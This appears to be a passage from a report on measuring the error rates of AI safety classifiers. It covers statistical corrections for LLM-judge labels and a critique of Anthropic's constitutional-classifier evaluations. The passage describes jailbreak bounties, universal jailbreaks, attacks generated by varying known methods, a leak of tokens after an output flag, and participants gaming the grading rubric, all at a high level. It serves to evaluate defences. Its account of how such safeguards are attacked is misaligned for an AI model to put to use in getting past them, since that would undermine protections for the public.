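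Pinterest uses a related method that is more likely to select content with more views and a higher risk score. It adds a small constant to every score so that low-scoring content can still be selected, then weights each selected item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

These methods remain unbiased when a kind of harm gets low scores, but can become less precise. If the pharmacy labelled all 2,000 high-scoring requests and a random 1,000 of the others, it would find the 35 misses from the covered categories and about three orders in another person's name. Each of those three would represent about 97 requests. The 95% interval for recall would run from 44% to 88%, wider than the interval from labelling 3,000 requests chosen at random.

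A better approach is to group requests by something besides the classifier's output. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies errors that a model makes with high confidence because its training data left something out. For example, a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats may confidently call a white dog a cat. Such errors tend to cluster, since every white dog causes the same mistake. The paper's method groups items with similar features and scores, labels one from each group, and then concentrates further labelling on the groups where errors appear.

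The pharmacy could group its unflagged requests by meaning. Suppose one group contains 1,000 requests about relatives' medicines, including the 285 harmful orders. Labelling 300 requests from that group would find about 86 misses, while labelling 300 chosen at random from all unflagged requests would find about one. Information outside the message, such as whether the customer's name matches the patient's, can also help. To estimate the overall error rate, the developers still need to sample every group and weight the results by group size, because sampling mainly from groups with many misses would make the rate look too high.

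### Correcting a language model's labels

Since labelling tens of thousands of requests by hand is expensive, the developers might give a language model the statement of purpose and have it judge all of them. They can correct for its mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Its sensitivity, s, is another name for its recall, and its specificity, c, is the share of harmless requests that it labels harmless. If π is the true share of harmful requests, the share that the model labels harmful is:

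p = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the authors of a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease:

π = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language models that act as judges. People label a calibration set, which the developers use to estimate s and c. The margin of error has to reflect the sizes of both the calibration set and the test set.

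Suppose the pharmacy's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It labels about 550 of the 1,254 flagged requests harmful, for an apparent precision of 44%. The correction gives (0.439 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or 54%, which is the correct precision.

Among the unflagged requests, the same judge correctly labels 256 of the 320 misses as harmful, but it also labels 984 harmless requests as harmful. Without a correction, recall would appear to be 35%. The correction gives the true figures of 320 misses and 68% recall, but only if the developers know the judge's specificity almost exactly. If they estimated it as 98.8% instead of 99%, they would calculate 70 misses and a recall of 91%. An estimate of 98.7% would give a negative number of misses. Estimating the specificity to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 human labels on harmless requests, and the developers would learn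 more by using those labels to count misses directly.

Other work also shows that classification errors can distort estimates of low rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to find reviews of scientific papers that made the same criticism. With those figures, the correction reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2%, but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the model's detections wrong.

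Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than a direct count from the same number of human labels. If the judge is equally accurate on positive and negative items, it has to be right at least 85% of the time, even in the best case, where half of the items are positive. By their formula, the required accuracy rises to about 99.7% at the pharmacy's miss rate of 0.32%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

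The correction can also fail for reasons other than rare misses:

- The judge may report no problems at all. The automatic check that could block the coffee-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. As Zhang, Wang and Lei point out, the formula then gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is.
- The calibration set may be too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels from which to estimate specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.
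- The judge may perform differently on the items it is correcting. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same calibration for both models in that subject led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

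The pharmacy could easily make the last mistake. Suppose its judge detects 95% of harmful requests in the three covered categories but only 5% of orders in another person's name, and never mislabels a harmless request. If the calibration set contains only the covered categories, the developers will estimate a sensitivity of 95%. Among the unflagged requests, the judge will find about 33 of the 35 misses from the covered categories and 14 of the 285 missed orders in another person's name. Correcting this total of 47 or 48 for the estimated sensitivity gives 50 misses, so recall appears to be 93%. The calibration set must therefore come from the same unflagged requests, and the purpose group must label it.

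### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name, which uses the human labels to measure the machine's average error. The method makes no assumptions about how good the machine's labels are. In its basic form, the estimate is the average machine label on the items without human labels, plus the average of the human label minus the machine label on the items that have both.

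Suppose the purpose group again finds 10 misses among 3,000 unflagged requests. The judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity labels 38 of the same requests harmful, including 8 of the 10 misses. It therefore overstates the rate by 28 in 3,000, or 0.93 percentage points. It labels 1.26% of the other unflagged requests harmful, so the estimated rate among them is 1.26% − 0.93%, or about 0.33%.

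That estimate is good, but its margin of error is larger than if the developers had ignored the judge. The human labels alone contain 10 misses that vary by chance from sample to sample, while the human and machine labels differ on 32 requests, and that number varies more. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by adding a weight, λ, which controls how much the machine labels count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula as:

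Estimate = λ × (machine average on unlabelled items) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) on labelled items

Setting λ to 0 removes the effect of the machine labels, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the machine labels are biased, so developers can choose the value that gives the smallest margin of error. For the pharmacy's judge, the best value is about 0.2, which makes the 3,000 human labels as informative as about 3,600. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% would make them as informative as about 8,500.

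The human-labelled requests have to be a random sample of the requests the developers want to measure. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased when the share of harmful items differs between the two sets. If the pharmacy used a calibration set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, its first judge would understate the harmful share of that set by 9.5 points. Adding 9.5 points to the 1.26% from real traffic would give a miss rate of 10.8%, more than 30 times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use such a set because it estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, as long as both are the same on real traffic.

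Fiedler found in simulations that PPI++ remained more reliable than the Rogan–Gladen correction as judges became less accurate. PPI++ needs new human labels for each classifier the developers compare, but those labels also protect its estimate from changes in the judge's accuracy. Its usual margin of error assumes a reasonably large number of misses in the human sample, so with only ten misses, the developers should also report the interval from the direct count.

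## Judging a published evaluation: Anthropic's constitution-trained classifiers

Anthropic's two papers on constitution-trained classifiers describe their tests in enough detail to trace where each test came from. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype trained on a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then a later system trained on a constitution about chemical weapons alone. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested several successors that again covered all four kinds of weapon. The table applies the five provenance questions to the main tests.

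| Test | Who wrote the rules? | Who chose the situations? | Who wrote the text? | Who labelled it? | Who set the criterion of success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: bounty on the prototype | Anthropic | Anthropic, through ten target questions | Participants | A language model with a rubric | Anthropic: no single attack answers all ten questions |
| 2025: 5,681 generated attacks | Anthropic | Anthropic, through ten target questions | Anthropic, using software and language models | A language model with a rubric | Anthropic: few attacks get a harmful answer |
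| 2025: 5,000 real conversations | Anthropic | Users | Users | Nobody | Anthropic: few extra refusals |
| 2025: chemistry questions | Anthropic | Exam writers and chatbot users | Exam writers and chatbot users | Nobody (Anthropic treated them as harmless) | Anthropic: few blocks |
| 2026: about 7,000 attacks by red teamers | Anthropic | Anthropic, through target questions | People whose attacks were not in the training data | A language model with a rubric | Anthropic: few harmful answers go unflagged |
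| 2026: a month of real traffic | Anthropic | Users | Users | Nobody | Anthropic: few flagged queries |
| 2026: bounty on the final system | Anthropic | Anthropic, through eight target questions | Participants | A language model with a rubric | Anthropic: few attacks answer more than five questions |

Anthropic wrote the rules and set the criterion for every test. The tests differ mainly in who chose the situations, and this largely determines which errors in the constitution each test could expose.

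### Refusals of harmless requests

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Sharma and colleagues say this was because they favoured robustness when they designed the classifiers and set the thresholds. They then greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. The later system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations.

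These two figures are not directly comparable, because the later system screened only for chemical weapons and the 0.38 points are an increase rather than a total. A third system, which applied the improved method to the prototype's subject, is a closer comparison. It refused about 1.74% of traffic.

In a sample of 5,000, a rise of 0.38 percentage points is 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary of the 2025 paper, the rise was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to measure the rise precisely, so the classifiers may still have added refusals. A sample this size could also miss an uncommon wrongful ban. If a ban affected one conversation in 10,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 showed it.

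An average over all traffic also understates the effect on the people most likely to be blocked. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from the public log WildChat, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on ordinary traffic. A language model selected these conversations by topic, without judging whether they were harmless, so some of the blocks may have been correct.

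Results on exam questions varied more. The classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers had trouble understanding complex technical content. Their evidence is that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness. But an overly broad rule could cause similar blocks, and telling the two causes apart would require reading the blocked questions.

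Sharma and colleagues also tested how much the list of harmless categories mattered. The list covers ordinary chemistry, ordinary requests on other subjects, and harmful requests on other subjects, such as counterfeiting money. It includes the last group because this classifier is meant to catch only requests about chemical weapons.

The researchers removed one group at a time from the training data and retrained the classifiers. Performance fell in each case, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most to both classifiers. This is good evidence that the listed categories help, but it could not show whether the list is complete, because the researchers could only remove categories they had already thought of.

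Cunningham and colleagues used much more real traffic. From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, they ran their final system in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real messages without affecting what users see. The system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the 2026 paper, presents the final design's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the original figure was an increase in refused conversations, while the new one is the total share of queries flagged, and the two systems had different constitutions. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures for production traffic imply a drop of just under a third, since their version of the older design, which judged inputs and outputs separately, refused 0.073% of queries. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%,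 but cost more to run.

The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues counted every flagged query. They do not report that anyone labeled the flagged queries, so the figure is not a measured false positive rate. At this rate, a million queries would produce 500 flags, few enough for people to read them all and judge them by the constitution's purpose.

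### Wrongful bans in real use

Real traffic can reveal that the constitution bans something it should allow, because users don't base their requests on the constitution. Counting refusals gives a first warning, and reading the refused messages can show which rule caused the refusals.

Users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 have met blocks that may have such a cause. Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that encoded data, including the strings that programmers' tools use to identify changes to code, can trigger the filters. The company's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* identifies these filters as Constitutional Classifiers. The instructions that Sharma and colleagues published for their 2025 input classifier told it to flag any attempt to teach the AI a cipher, whatever the message contained. If the newer classifiers learned from a similar rule, they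 might have become more likely to flag encoded text in general. A test generated from that rule would count a block on a harmless cipher as correct, although the user would see it as an error.

Anthropic's handling of biology questions shows how much a policy can affect refusals. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose this deliberately to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology queries sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%.

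Anthropic adopted the original ban knowingly, so it was not strictly a specification error. But a classifier that enforced it perfectly would still have blocked requests from people who wanted help understanding their lab results.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses. A buyer would need that figure as well as the 85% figure to tell whether the classifier had become more accurate.

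### Generated attacks with unfamiliar methods

To measure how well the later 2025 system resisted attack, Sharma and colleagues started with ten questions about chemical weapons. They combined many jailbreaking methods to produce different versions of each question, then removed those that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

The researchers had also used some of these methods to create variations for the training data, so they set aside 5,681 attempts that used only methods absent from training. They report that the model with classifiers blocked 95% of these attempts, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%.

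This is a stricter test than a random split, but it holds out only the method of attack, not the subject. Every attempt used one of the same ten questions. The result shows that the classifiers can recognise subjects from the constitution when they are disguised in unfamiliar ways. It is little evidence of how the classifiers handle subjects the constitution leaves out.

The number of attempts can also make the result look more precise than it is. With 5,681 attempts, the sampling error is about 0.6 points either way, but only for attacks on these ten questions. Questions can vary greatly in difficulty. In the bounty on the prototype, the hardest question appeared in four successful reports and the easiest in more than 30.

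Output classifiers did better on the held-out subset than on attempts made with familiar methods. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The prompts were new to the input classifier, but the answers they produced may have resembled the output classifier's training data. The held-out methods were also more likely to make the model give poor answers, which may have looked more suspicious to the output classifier.

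It is also not entirely clear which attempts the 95% covers. Anthropic's summary gives the same 4.4% success rate for attacks on the guarded model as the paper, but describes the test as 10,000 generated prompts and does not mention the held-out subset. If the 95% includes familiar attack methods, it is weaker evidence about new ones.

### Attacks by people

Anthropic invited 405 people to the bounty on the prototype, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval: about 3,200 to 7,400). The top reward of $15,000 was for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten target questions. Nobody found one, even when an answer needed only half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer to count.

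One report at first seemed to succeed because a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error, which is a good reason to have people attack the whole system.

The bounty result comes from the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and the 0.38-point increase comes from a different system, so the two results should not be combined. Sharma and colleagues also tested a sample of the bounty's prompts on classifiers built with the improved method, and a smaller share succeeded than the 0.5% that had got past the prototype. But participants had designed those prompts to defeat the prototype, and the researchers acknowledge that people who could adapt to the new classifiers might have done better.

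Later tests with people support that caution. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. According to Anthropic's summary, 339 people took part over a week, four got the system to answer all eight test questions, and one of those four used a universal jailbreak. When Cunningham and colleagues later ran a bounty on their version of the older design, participants found four attacks that got the model to answer every target question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

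#### Grading the answers

In both papers, a language model graded the answers. For each target question, models without safeguards wrote sample answers, and another model turned the points those answers shared into a rubric. The grader then counted how many of those points appeared in a participant's answer.

Participants in the first bounty exploited this rubric more than they defeated the classifiers. Some high-scoring answers contained many of the expected technical details but not the context needed to act on them. One scored 8 out of 12, close to the 9.2 average for unguarded answers, although the researchers judged it less useful than an unguarded answer. Such scoring errors make the classifiers look weaker than they were.

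The rubric could also make the classifiers look stronger, because the constitution influenced the grading as well as the training. The published instructions for writing a rubric include the chemical-weapons constitution's list of harmful topics and a list of potentially harmless ones. They advise leaving out harmless topics unless they are essential to the answer. If the list of potentially harmless topics included something dangerous by mistake, an answer that supplied it might earn no points.

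The grader in the public demonstration refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

#### The 2026 tests

Cunningham and colleagues built a test from about 7,000 exchanges collected in earlier red teaming, using only exchanges from people whose work had never gone into the training data. This separation by author is a strength, but Anthropic's bounties give all participants the same target questions, so the training and test data may well share questions.

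The researchers then ran a new bounty on the final system. Participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. The researchers define this as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table compares this result with those from the bounties on earlier designs. The 95% intervals are calculated from the number of findings, assuming that findings are independent random events.

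| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

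The final system had the lowest rate and may well be harder to break, but these counts don't establish that. Its interval overlaps all the others. If the final system and the older design were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that the final system accounted for one or none of their 14 combined findings. The conditions also changed between bounties. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and used the classifiers to guard newer models.

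A bounty's results also depend on who takes part and how much access they have. Participants who attacked the two-stage version found no single attack that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic reports that government testers from the United States and the United Kingdom were more effective when they had deeper access to its systems.

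### Choices made on the test data

Both papers describe a choice that may have been based on the same data as the reported score. In the 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds for the input and output classifiers by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset without exceeding set limits on false positives. They measured false positives on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals.

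The 5,681 held-out attempts are a subset of the jailbreak dataset, and the researchers do not say whether they excluded these attempts when choosing the thresholds. If they did not, the 95% is probably slightly too high. The effect should be small, because they chose only two thresholds using thousands of attempts, and it could not explain an increase from 14% to 95%.

The same choice could affect the false positives on chemistry conversations, since those conversations also came from WildChat. It does not affect the 0.38-point increase, because the researchers did not use the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations to set the thresholds.

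In the 2026 paper, the choice concerns how to combine two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues take a weighted average of their scores:

Combined score = α × (first classifier's score) + (1 − α) × (second classifier's score)

For each pair, the researchers chose the weight α that let the fewest attacks succeed on the test set, then reported the attack success rate on that same set. This gives a pair an advantage over a single classifier, which has no weight to adjust.

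The advantage was probably slight for the best pair, a small language model and a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity. Equal weights worked almost as well as the best weights, so most of the improvement must have come from combining the classifiers. The final system uses weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

The researchers also used the same exchanges to compare several ways of training the probe. If they chose the design with the lowest attack success rate, that rate is probably somewhat too low. They could have avoided both problems by reserving some red teamers' attacks for the final score. The shadow deployment and the final bounty are better evidence about the finished system because both provided new data.

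### A missing harmful category

Neither paper discusses whether its tests could reveal a kind of harm that the constitution omits. Most of the tests probably could not, given where they came from.

The published chemical-weapons constitution defines most of its harmful topics by reference to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty list of restricted chemicals. If an equally dangerous chemical were missing from that list, the classifier might never learn to block questions about it, as with the pharmacy's missing rule. The target questions would probably omit the chemical too, because a developer who thought to include it there would also have added it to the constitution.

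In the second case, the bounty would not reveal the problem, however many people took part. Participants earned rewards for getting answers to Anthropic's questions, so they had no reason to test other subjects. After the first bounty, Anthropic excluded nine reports because they targeted the wrong subject. That rule is sensible for a competition, but such reports would be the most likely to contain evidence of a missing category.

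The generated attacks have the same limit because they are variations on ten chosen questions. The 7,000 exchanges have it too, even though the people who wrote them were carefully separated.

Real traffic could reveal a missing category, since Anthropic does not choose what users ask. But both papers count only the messages that the system refused or flagged, and neither reports labelling a sample of the messages it allowed, where requests in a missing category would most likely be. Requests for help with weapons are also so rare that a random sample of 5,000 conversations might contain none.

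There is an exception if specialists chose the target questions from their own analysis of how an attack might happen, without relying on the constitution. A question could then fall outside the constitution's rules, and a high success rate on it would point to the gap. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that match realistic threats, and the large differences between questions in their bounty might include evidence of such a gap. But neither paper explains who chose the questions or whether those people had seen the constitution.

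Anthropic could get stronger evidence by asking weapons specialists to write target questions from a statement of the constitution's purpose, before they see its rules. It could also reserve part of a bounty for harmful subjects that participants choose themselves, with specialists judging the answers. Outside evaluators could also reveal a danger that no target question had covered. Anthropic credits the government testers with identifying areas where its threat models might need more evidence.
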